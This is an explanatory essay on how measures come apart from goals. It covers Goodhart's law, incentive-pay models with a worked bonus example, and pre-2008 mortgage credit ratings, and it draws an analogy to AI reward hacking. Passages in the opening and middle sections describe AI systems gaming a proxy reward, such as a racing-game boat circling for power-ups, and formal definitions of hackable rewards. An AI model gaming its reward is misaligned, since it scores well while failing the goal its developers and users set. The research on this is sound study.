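# Proxy capture in markets and institutions as an analogue of reward hacking

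## How a measure comes apart from the goal it stands for

Companies, markets and public bodies often cannot directly observe what they want, so they pay, rank and license people by something they can count. The American retailer Sears, for instance, used to pay its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. Sears presumably wanted them to find and fix real faults, but mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, which raised profit just as well. California officials prepared to shut down Sears's repair business across the state, and in 1992 Sears abolished the commission plan. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a survey of the economics of incentives, describes this case and several like it.

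The *goal* is what the people who set up a measure want, such as cars that run, loans that borrowers repay or patients who recover. A *proxy* is a measurable signal they use in place of the goal, such as the profit on authorised repairs. *Gaming* means raising the proxy by actions that do not serve the goal. *Proxy capture* occurs when a whole market or institution has come to serve its proxy at the expense of the goal.

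Proxy capture is a nonstandard working term. It differs from the better-known regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, because it can occur without that control. An honest, well-funded inspector who is suspicious of the industry can still approve bad products if approval depends on a test score that producers have learned to raise. The two can also occur together, since an industry with influence over its regulator may use it to keep a test that suits the industry.

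*Reward hacking* is the corresponding failure in artificial intelligence, in which a system scores well on the reward its developers use to train or test it but does worse at what they wanted. It is most familiar from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs more than others so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Computer scientists noticed the likeness to institutions early. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, and the same sentence mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

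### Kerr, Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, collected examples of reward systems that encourage the behaviour the rewarder is trying to discourage. In one example, a large American insurance company measured its health claims division's accuracy in paying surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained loudly when underpaid but mostly kept quiet when overpaid. A doctor's statement often left open which of two operations the patient had had, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, which was another target. New employees soon learned an informal rule to pay when in doubt.

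Some of Kerr's evidence is less clear. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for judging the person competent. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. It is hard to say how many of those findings the higher fee accounts for, though Kerr treats its influence as obvious. People who reach such a hearing are probably not a random sample of the elderly, and there is no comparison county that paid flat fees.

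Kerr put much of the blame on managers' fascination with an "objective" criterion and their attention to the most visible parts of a job. He also listed hypocrisy, in which the rewarder is getting exactly the behaviour it wants and only professes to want something else. Fixing the measure is harder in such cases.

Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made a statistical version of the point while discussing British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the original version, in which a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once officials rely on it to control something. Goodhart, a long-serving adviser at the Bank of England, seems to have been surprised by how well known the law became. He called it "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*.

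Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, concerns people more than statistics. The more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about social processes goes further than Goodhart's law. When teachers drill pupils for an exam, the exam may become a worse test of learning, and the drilling may also make the pupils' education worse. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with identifying the problem first and Goodhart with discovering it independently.

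The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces it to a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the rewording in 1996 and Strathern with making it popular.

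The slogan version of Goodhart's law leaves out the people who set the target. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, observes that authorities often want to show that they have met their targets, so they may ignore manipulation they notice in order to claim success. This is close to the hypocrisy Kerr describes, and it means that the people best placed to detect gaming may have little reason to look for it.

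### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The failure is also less automatic and uniform than Strathern's sentence makes it sound. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which matter more as optimisation pressure increases, that is, as someone pushes a proxy upwards harder, faster or with more search.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. When a proxy equals the goal plus random error, the highest scores on average include a lot of favorable error, so they overstate how well the goal is met. An investor who picks last year's best-performing funds, for example, selects for both skill and luck, and the luck does not carry over. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

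*Extremal* failure occurs when pressure pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Hours worked may track output well in a factory where everyone works between 35 and 45 hours a week, but the owner can infer very little from that about output at 80 hours.

In *causal* failure, the person in charge acts on the proxy, and doing so breaks the proxy's link with the goal. A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University imagines a government that tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of rings. Couples marry anyway, and people also have children outside marriage.

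*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. The food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose on the previous year. Gibbons recounts that managers delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, at some cost to the firm. Tying the bonus to a threshold made this worse, because managers who were sure to meet the target had no reason to increase that year's earnings further and good reason to move some of them into the next year.

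Only the adversarial kind is gaming in the sense defined above, though the four often occur together. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More observations can correct a formula fitted to too narrow a range, but they do little to stop a manager from gaming a measure by choosing when the lorries leave.

Even plain noise varies a great deal in how much harm it does. Majka and El-Mhamdi model a proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy, and ask how the average value of G among cases where M exceeds a threshold changes as that threshold rises. If the goal and discrepancy both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, the average goal keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. If the goal and discrepancy are also independent, and the goal has three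 times the variance of the discrepancy, roughly three quarters of an extreme score comes from the goal.

The result changes when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors also tend to accompany small values of the goal. Selecting for ever higher M then drives the average value of the goal down to its minimum of zero, which is their strong form. The example is artificial, and they call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in real applications. Still, it suggests that a measure's accuracy in ordinary use is a poor guide to how well it will work under strong selection, because the errors that do the harm are too rare to show up much in ordinary use.

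### The economics of paying for a flawed measure

Many employers pay a fixed wage even where they could measure output, although standard economic theory held that pay for results should be common. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, proposed that a fixed wage can make sense when a job has several parts. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention to the parts it rewards. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may stop developing students' curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication to concentrate on the basic skills that the tests cover.

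In their main model, the cost of effort depends on the total attention a worker gives to all tasks, so raising the pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. The case for rewarding an activity therefore weakens as the competing activities become harder to measure, and the best contract can be a fixed wage even when one part of the job can be measured very well. This assumes that the teacher will do something worthwhile without a bonus. Kerr also allows that some employees care about doing the job well whatever the formal reward, in which case the employer benefits from work that its rewards did not produce.

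George Baker's 1992 and 2002 papers shifted attention to the measure itself and to how much the actions that raise it also advance the goal. Gibbons presents a version simple enough to solve by hand.

Suppose a worker chooses an amount *a* of useful effort and an amount *c* of gaming effort. The worker's disutility from effort is (a² + c²)/2, so each additional unit of either kind is more tiring than the one before. The goal is worth *a* to the employer, and gaming adds nothing to it. The measure is a + 2c, so a unit of gaming raises it twice as much as a unit of useful effort. The employer sees only the measure and pays a salary plus β for each unit of it.

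The worker chooses useful effort *a* and gaming *c* to maximise β(a + 2c) − (a² + c²)/2, where β is the bonus rate. One more unit of useful effort earns β and has a marginal cost of *a*, so the worker chooses a = β. One more unit of gaming earns 2β and has a marginal cost of *c*, so the worker chooses c = 2β. Changing the bonus rate changes both amounts, but the worker always does twice as much gaming as useful effort.

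Net value is the goal minus the cost of all effort, or β − (β² + 4β²)/2, which simplifies to β − 2.5β². The cost includes effort spent on gaming because the employer has to offer terms that make the whole job worth taking. The bonus cancels out because it only moves money from employer to worker.

| Bonus rate β | Useful effort a | Gaming c | Measure a + 2c | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
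| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −1.5 |

Net value peaks at 0.1 when β = 0.2, falls back to zero at β = 0.4, and reaches −1.5 at β = 1. The measure rises as 5β throughout, so an employer who watches only the measure sees steady improvement. If gaming were impossible, the measure would equal *a*, the best bonus rate would be 1, and net value would reach 0.5. A weak incentive on the flawed measure can therefore achieve a fifth of the attainable value, but a strong one is much worse than no incentive.

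The general formula in Gibbons separates two properties of a measure. *Scaling* is how strongly effort moves the measure compared with the goal. *Alignment* is the angle between the direction in which effort moves the goal and the direction in which it moves the measure. Here the goal's vector is (1, 0) and the measure's is (1, 2). The best bonus rate is the length of the goal's vector divided by the length of the measure's, times the cosine of the angle between them, which gives 1/√5 × 1/√5, or 0.2.

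An employer can correct bad scaling by changing the rate, but not bad alignment. No rate can yield a net value above the undistorted 0.5 times the square of that cosine. If a unit of gaming moved the measure half as much as a unit of honest work, instead of twice as much, the employer could get a net value of 0.4 from the same worker. Making gaming less effective is therefore worth far more here than fine-tuning the bonus.

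Baker also concluded that a high correlation between a measure and a goal does not make the measure a good basis for bonuses. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has reason to neglect the long run. The choice of measure should depend on which actions the bonus induces, and data from a time without the bonus may be of little help in predicting them.

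The worked example leaves out two ways that bonuses can do harm. Useful effort never falls in it, and all the harm comes from effort wasted on gaming. Gibbons points out that the cost function assumes the two activities don't compete for the worker's attention. When they do compete, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a stronger bonus can reduce useful work. The example also leaves out people like the Sears customers, who paid for the gaming without being party to the contract.

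There is some evidence that firms act as the theory recommends. Van der Stede and Vargus (2006), in *Performance Measure Properties*, found that car dealerships put the most weight in managers' pay on measures that are less open to distortion and manipulation. The dealerships also used promotions and autonomy, which superiors grant after the fact, to deter manipulation of the formal measure. Incentive pay also works well in the right job. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a company that installs car windscreens, where output rose after a switch from salaries to piece rates. Fitting windscreens, unlike most jobs, is narrow work with results that are easy to check.

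Employers can do more than change the bonus rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) shows that a manager's judgement and an objective measure can reinforce each other. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) argues that firms do best to hire managers who already care about whatever the firm measures poorly, which makes strong bonuses on the well-measured part safer.

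The advice to weaken incentives on a distorted measure has exceptions. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) finds that more distortion can call for stronger monetary incentives when workers also consider their careers and how today's results will change tomorrow's targets.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues ask a related question about AI: when *could* pushing up a proxy reward make things worse? They call a proxy reward *hackable* with respect to the true reward if some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. More exactly, write J for the total reward that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns on average. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

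J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, whether or not training would ever lead the system from π to π′. The reason given is that nobody can predict well which policies a training process will pass through.

Their illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is safe as long as the robot cleans each room either always or never. If the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room, this proxy is hackable too, because cleaning only the attic one day in ten earns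 an average of 0.1, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 but is worth ten times as much to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include every randomized one, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. The geometry resembles that of the bonus model. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some change raises one and lowers the other. In the worked example, trading one unit of useful effort for one unit of gaming raises the measure by 1 and lowers the goal by 1.

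The definition from Skalse and colleagues rules out nearly every proxy, so it gives little help in choosing between them. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that it is too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative. The alternative definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates and builds on, starts from a reference policy under which proxy and true reward correlate. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This sets a threshold for harm, which is β = 0.4 in the worked example if the reference is an employer who pays no bonus. The alternative also seems fairer for institutions, where the practical question is usually whether people would be better off without the target.

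In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly describe reward hacking as training that shifts a model towards outputs with a high proxy reward and a worse true result. They expect it to grow with optimisation pressure, because strong search reaches unusual outputs on which the evaluator had little training data. In some experiments on AI systems, the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapses. Net value in the bonus model changes more gradually, but it also rises before it falls. An employer who tried a rate of 0.1, then 0.2, and found that both helped would have had no warning about 0.6.

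## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three large rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave their highest grade, AAA, to most of the securities, by value, that banks created from American home loans. Within about two years they had downgraded much of that AAA-rated debt. The goal was bonds that repay their holders, and the proxy was the letter grade. Few people between the home buyer and the final investor had much to gain by checking whether highly rated bonds were likely to be repaid.

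### How home loans became AAA bonds

A bank can sell home loans to investors by pooling thousands of them and selling claims on the payments. In the simplest version, every investor gets the same share of whatever comes in. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) describes the version that mattered here, in which the issuer divides the claims into *tranches* with different priority. Losses fall on the lowest tranche until nothing is left of it, and only then on the next one up.

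Suppose a $100 million pool of mortgages backs a senior tranche of $75 million, a middle tranche of $17 million and a bottom tranche of $8 million. If the loans lose $20 million, the bottom tranche loses everything, the middle tranche loses $12 million and the senior tranche loses nothing. The senior tranche is therefore much safer than the average loan in the pool.

Issuers then bought lower-ranking tranches from many mortgage pools, combined them into a new pool and cut that into tranches too. This was one kind of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO (other CDOs held company loans or bonds). Suppose a CDO holds only middle tranches like the one above, and three quarters of it is AAA. If every mortgage pool loses 20%, each middle tranche loses 12/17 of its value, about 71%. The CDO then has 29 cents on the dollar left to meet 75 cents of AAA claims, so its AAA investors lose about 61%,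 while the senior investors in the original pools lose nothing. The CDO's top tranche is safe only if mortgage pools rarely suffer heavy losses together, so its rating depends heavily on the correlation the rater assumes.

To rate part of a deal AAA, the agency simulated the pool's losses many times and looked for a level that they would almost never exceed. For a seven-year AAA tranche, Fitch allowed at most a 0.08% chance, or one in 1,250, that losses would exceed that level, according to *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009). If a pool had no more than that chance of losing over 30%, up to 70% of the deal could be AAA. AAA made up 11.6% of the rated value of corporate bonds between 1997 and 2007, compared with 84.1% for the CDOs that Griffin and Tang studied.

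Regulation gave investors a reason to want high ratings for their own sake. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) gives the example of a life insurer that needs $10 of capital for every $100 it holds in a B-rated bond, but only 40 cents if the bond is rated AA or better. Banks and broker-dealers had similar rules, and many pension funds could buy only highly rated debt. As Benmelech and Dlugosz point out, a fund restricted to investment-grade debt could not buy B-rated company loans, but it could buy a AAA tranche backed by a pool of them. That tranche also paid more interest than a company bond with the same rating. For such a buyer, the rating determined what it could hold as well as providing information about risk, so it had little reason to object to a generous rating.

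The rules do not fully explain the demand for AAA specifically. Money market funds could hold any of the top three grades, yet issuers produced very little AA. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that many investors sorted bonds into AAA, which they took to be riskless, and everything else.

The seller of the bonds paid for the rating, an arrangement known as *issuer-pays*. The fee for an average-sized CDO was typically about $500,000. The investment bank arranging the deal would propose a structure, hear the agency's preliminary view and argue about the assumptions. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract, keep the result secret and use another agency. The agencies also gave banks free access to their rating software, so a bank often knew roughly how large a AAA tranche the agency would approve before it applied.

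The ratings failed on a scale unprecedented in structured finance. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been AAA. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample of CDOs were intact. Three things seem to have happened: issuers picked the raters that gave the highest ratings, raters relaxed their standards to win business, and the statistical models stopped working because lenders had changed their behaviour. These causes differ in who was at fault and what would have helped.

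### The arithmetic of rating shopping

*Rating shopping* means asking several raters for a grade and using only the most favourable. It can inflate ratings even if every rater is honest and right on average.

Suppose two agencies grade the same bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The higher grade equals the average of the two grades plus half the gap between them. The difference between the grades has a standard deviation of √2σ, and the average gap is √(2/π) times that. Since the average of the two grades is unbiased, the higher grade is too high by half the average gap, which is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. With three agencies, the highest grade is too high by an average of 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.85σ. This is the regressional failure described in the previous section, except that here somebody selects for the error on purpose.

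| Grades the issuer collects | Average inflation of the best | If σ is 0.2 notches | If σ is 2 notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.11 notches | 1.13 notches |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.17 notches | 1.69 notches |

A *notch* is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A−. Shared errors among the agencies reduce the inflation, because an issuer gains nothing by asking a second agency that makes the same mistake. With two agencies, the inflation is 0.56σ if their errors are uncorrelated, but 0.40σ if the correlation is 0.5.

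The last two columns bear on why rating inflation became a serious problem only in the 2000s, although issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp, who modelled rating shopping in 2009, point to the growing complexity of the assets. Agencies nearly agree on a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by shopping around. But honest analysts can differ widely on a pool of tranches of other pools, and the most favourable of several ratings can be much too high.

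An investor who knows that the issuer asked three agencies can subtract 0.85σ from the published grade, and ratings shopping then does little harm. The investor can't make that correction when the rejected grades stay secret, and a capital rule based on the published letter doesn't include it.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found some evidence of ratings shopping. Among the mortgage and other asset-backed tranches that CDOs held, those rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if a second agency would have rated them lower. Tranches rated only by S&P did worst. But more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, so Benmelech and Dlugosz doubted that shopping could account for the collapse.

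Rating shopping is even harder to reconcile with the evidence from CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. Of the AAA capital rated by Moody's or S&P, 84.7% was rated by both, and the two agencies nearly always agreed on AAA. If a bank needs AAA from both, the stricter agency limits the size of the tranche. With two honest raters, the AAA tranche would then be 0.56σ too small on average, rather than too large.

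Griffin and colleagues also found that CDOs rated by both agencies performed worse than those rated by only one. The odds of a formal default event for deals with one rating were 0.28 times those for deals with both, or 0.37 times after adjusting for the yield at issue. Yet investors had accepted a yield four or five hundredths of a percentage point lower on deals with both ratings. On an average CDO, that was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, three times the typical fee for a rating. Shopping alone does not explain the worse performance, because if it were the only problem, investors would have been right to accept a lower yield for a second rating.

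This contradicts the pattern in Benmelech and Dlugosz, but that study followed the securities inside a set of CDOs, and its ratings data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs' own tranches to June 2010. Only about 11% of their deals had a single rating from Moody's or S&P, and those deals may have been unusual in other ways. It is safer to conclude that a second rating was worth much less than investors paid for it, since the evidence is too limited to show that it did harm.

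### Easing standards to win the deal

The alternative to shopping is *catering*, in which an agency stretches its own standards to avoid losing a customer. Eric Kolchinsky, a former head of CDO ratings at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal while in that job. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

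Testimony like this shows that the pressure existed, but not how much it affected the ratings. Griffin and Tang had unusually direct evidence on this, because one of the three agencies recorded its own model's result for each of 916 CDOs. On average, the model supported a AAA rating for 63.4% of a deal, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. The difference of 12.1 percentage points came from adjustments the agency made outside the model, 84% of which were upward.

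The agency made the largest adjustments to the deals with the least favourable model results. In the lowest fifth of deals by model result, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth, it added almost nothing. Very different pools therefore ended up with AAA tranches of broadly similar size.

An agency may have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager, insurance or a cash reserve that the model ignores. The agencies say openly that a committee decides the rating. But Griffin and Tang found that such features explained very little of the variation in adjustments. Deals with more generous adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades, although they should have held up better if the adjustments had reflected real strengths. They estimated that an adjustment ten points larger was associated with about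 20 to 40% higher odds of a more severe downgrade.

The agency published a maximum default probability for each grade, but almost none of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the AAA limit. More than nine in ten met only the limit for AA, two notches lower. Around 1 April 2007 the agency began applying its published limit to new deals but kept using the looser one for old deals. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. They estimate that under the published limits and with no adjustments, the tranches sold as AAA would have been rated BBB on average.

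None of this proves that analysts knowingly inflated ratings. American regulators reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few that were embarrassing. Downgrades are also an imperfect measure of error, because the same agencies issue them. An agency that returned to its model after the crisis would have downgraded the deals with the largest adjustments first, regardless of how the loans performed.

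Griffin and colleagues tested the motive more directly, using the assumptions of both Moody's and S&P for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how far defaults would move together differed by 57%. Where Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche ten points larger than S&P's model did, S&P added about seven points to its own result. In the opposite case, Moody's added about 3.5. An agency that sets its grades independently has no reason to make such adjustments. Each agency later gave heavier downgrades to the deals whose assets it had originally thought riskier than the other agency had, so both seem to have gone back to their own models' original results.

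Competition explains less well why S&P's adjustments also tracked the difference between the models when S&P's own model was the more generous one and S&P had no competitor to match. Griffin and colleagues plausibly suggest that banks usually designed their tranches around Moody's model, so S&P's adjustment was whatever gap remained. They also accept that S&P may have had information outside its model that happened to agree with Moody's.

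A comparison of the types of CDO in Griffin and Tang's sample suggests that the adjustments were not the main cause of the collapse.

| What the CDO held | AAA share of the deal | Average adjustment (points) | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage and other asset-backed securities | 79.8% | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 71.5% | 14.7 | 63.0% |
| Company bonds | 72.8% | 10.4 | 24.0% |
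| Company loans | 72.6% | 16.0 | 30.0% |

CDOs of company loans had the largest adjustments but mostly kept their ratings, while CDOs of mortgage securities had the smallest adjustments and performed worst. Within each type, larger adjustments went with worse results, but the difference in results between the two types must come mainly from what the agencies believed about the underlying assets. The agencies took those assets' default probabilities from their credit ratings, so any error in rating the mortgage securities carried over to the CDOs built from them.

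The clearest case of a rating agency easing its standards came after the crisis, in commercial mortgages, which are loans on offices, shops and hotels. In July 2011 S&P found inconsistencies in how it rated "fusion" deals, which mix large and small loans, and withdrew its preliminary rating from a $1.5 billion offering that was about to close. Issuers and investors were furious, and for more than a year nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion deal. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, show that S&P then eased its standards relative to other raters and recovered part of its business.

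This works as a natural experiment because several agencies rate the same tranche, which holds loan quality constant. An earlier draft, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (2016), reports that between January 2008 and July 2011 S&P never disagreed with Moody's or Fitch on a fusion tranche it rated alongside them. After S&P returned to rating fusion deals, its grades were higher by about a tenth of a notch, or by a fifth to a quarter of a notch excluding tranches that every agency rated AAA. The increase appeared only in large deals and for issuers with a large market share. S&P's grades did not change in other kinds of commercial mortgage deals, where it had lost no business.

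Losing business seems to have made S&P more lenient, although economists usually expect the threat of lost business to keep raters honest. The change was only a fifth of a notch, which could be read as reassuring given how strong a reason S&P had to win back customers. Baghai and Becker note that S&P may have won them back by cutting its prices or offering other terms, rather than through lenient ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, later barred S&P from rating fusion deals for a year from January 2015, and S&P paid about $58 million to settle the SEC's charges over the episode.

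### Models that lenders had outgrown

Even a rating agency with no interest in pleasing anyone would have misjudged the mortgages. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that the spread of securitisation, or pooling loans and selling them on, made the data the rating models relied on less reliable.

A lender who keeps a loan has reason to find out whether the borrower is about to lose a job or the house's valuation is too high. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information, because the lender cannot easily prove it to anyone else. An investor who buys the loan sees only hard information, mainly the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. The investor cannot pay extra for checks that nobody can verify, so a lender who expects to sell the loan has little reason to make them. Borrowers with the same score and deposit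 looked identical on paper in 1998 and 2006, but in 1998 lenders were more likely to have turned away those who seemed likely to default.

Lenders sold on about 30% of new subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Over the same years, they came to set interest rates by the numbers that investors could see. Credit score and loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Part of this increase may have come from credit scores becoming more accurate as data on subprime borrowers accumulated.

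The default predictions are stronger evidence. Rajan and colleagues fitted a standard default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders resold relatively few of their loans, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted too few, and the shortfall grew as securitisation spread. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, small deposits and little documentation, for whom a lender's own enquiries matter most. Better credit scores would not explain that pattern. As a check, they fitted the model to only the first part of the 1997–2000 period and predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. Those errors averaged about zero.

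Falling house prices may also explain part of the model's error, since they make default more likely for everyone and probably affect weak borrowers most. But the model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues added the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, and refitted the model as new data came in, about half the error remained. This test favors the model, because it uses house prices that no forecaster had at the time. This evidence suggests that changed lending and falling prices both mattered a great deal, and that an agency that had foreseen only one of them would still have been badly wrong.

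Goodhart originally observed that a pattern in past data tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control. This closely describes what happened here, with rating agencies and investors in place of the central bank. The pattern can collapse without anyone trying to deceive the model. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig), in its published 2015 version, nevertheless puts more weight on gaming by lenders, who had an incentive to make loans that scored well on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower.

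S&P refit its outdated model in November 2007, raising its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by approximately 60%, but by then the loans were already in the pools. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that about three quarters of the assets in the mortgage-heavy CDOs they studied were mortgages from 2005 and 2006, so even a modest error about those two years affected nearly every deal at once.

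### Whether it matters who pays

Many critics blamed the failure of these ratings on the issuer-pays model, in which the issuer of a security pays for its rating. The model is older than mortgage CDOs, and its effect can be tested because the agencies adopted it at different times. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

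The increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category. It appeared only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, where the issuer probably paid a higher fee or had more to gain from a better grade. A general improvement in corporate health cannot explain the change, because the benchmark is Moody's grades for the same bonds.

However, higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. When the issuer-paid agency was more optimistic about a company, that company tended to earn higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that companies share private information with the agencies they hire. If so, S&P had rated some companies too low before 1974 because it knew too little about them.

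Both findings could be correct. A rater can learn more from its customers and also favour them, and the value of its grades depends on which effect is larger. In the 1970s the products were ordinary company bonds, which are fairly easy to judge, so strong favouritism would have been easy to notice. Mortgage CDOs were opaque, and the same few investment banks brought deal after deal, so a refusal put much more revenue at risk. Issuers also had less private knowledge to share because, according to Rajan and colleagues, nobody had gathered the soft information. The benefits of issuer-pays in 1974 are therefore weak support for it in 2006. Griffin and colleagues also cite more recent research on corporate bonds by Cornaggia and Cornaggia, which found that issuer-paid ratings were the less accurate and less timely ones.

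Charging investors instead of issuers for ratings would also cause problems, because an investor whose capital requirement depends on a bond's grade may want a generous grade as much as the issuer does.

### Repairs after the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform law after the crisis, called for rating agencies' customers to disclose which ratings they had requested. It was also meant to remove credit ratings from financial regulation, and it required the SEC to study a system in which a central body, instead of the issuer, would choose which agency rates each new structured security.

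Disclosure works well against ratings shopping, because an investor who knows how many agencies the issuer approached can discount the best grade. It does little about catering, where no agency refuses and so there is no rejected grade to disclose. It may not even stop shopping. Baghai and Becker reported in 2016 that issuers of commercial mortgage securities still showed planned deals to several agencies in private, heard how large a safety margin each would require and then decided whom to hire. Griffin and colleagues wanted agencies to publish much more, including their assumptions, their fees and, above all, every discretionary departure from the model. Outsiders could then have seen the 12-point adjustments as they happened.

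Central assignment would have gone further. An agency that cannot win a deal by being lenient has no commercial reason to be lenient, so the plan would have addressed both shopping by issuers and catering by agencies. Pollution regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat have tried random assignment of auditors. The SEC reported on the idea in December 2012 but never adopted it. The plan would not have corrected a default model fitted to data from the wrong decade, and it left open how the central body would judge which agencies were good. If the evidence on catering is right, encouraging more agencies to compete, as European rules aimed to do, looks worse than doing nothing, because each additional agency gives the issuer another chance to find a lenient rating.

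Insurance regulators went furthest in replacing ratings. By mid-2009 the rating agencies had downgraded nearly 70% of mortgage securities originally rated AAA to below investment grade, according to the *Structured Securities Project* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates US state insurance regulators. Under the existing rules, the downgrades would have raised life insurers' capital charges for these securities from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion during the crisis. The NAIC decided that the ratings were too flawed to use and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the expected loss on each residential mortgage security. A year later it hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial mortgage securities.

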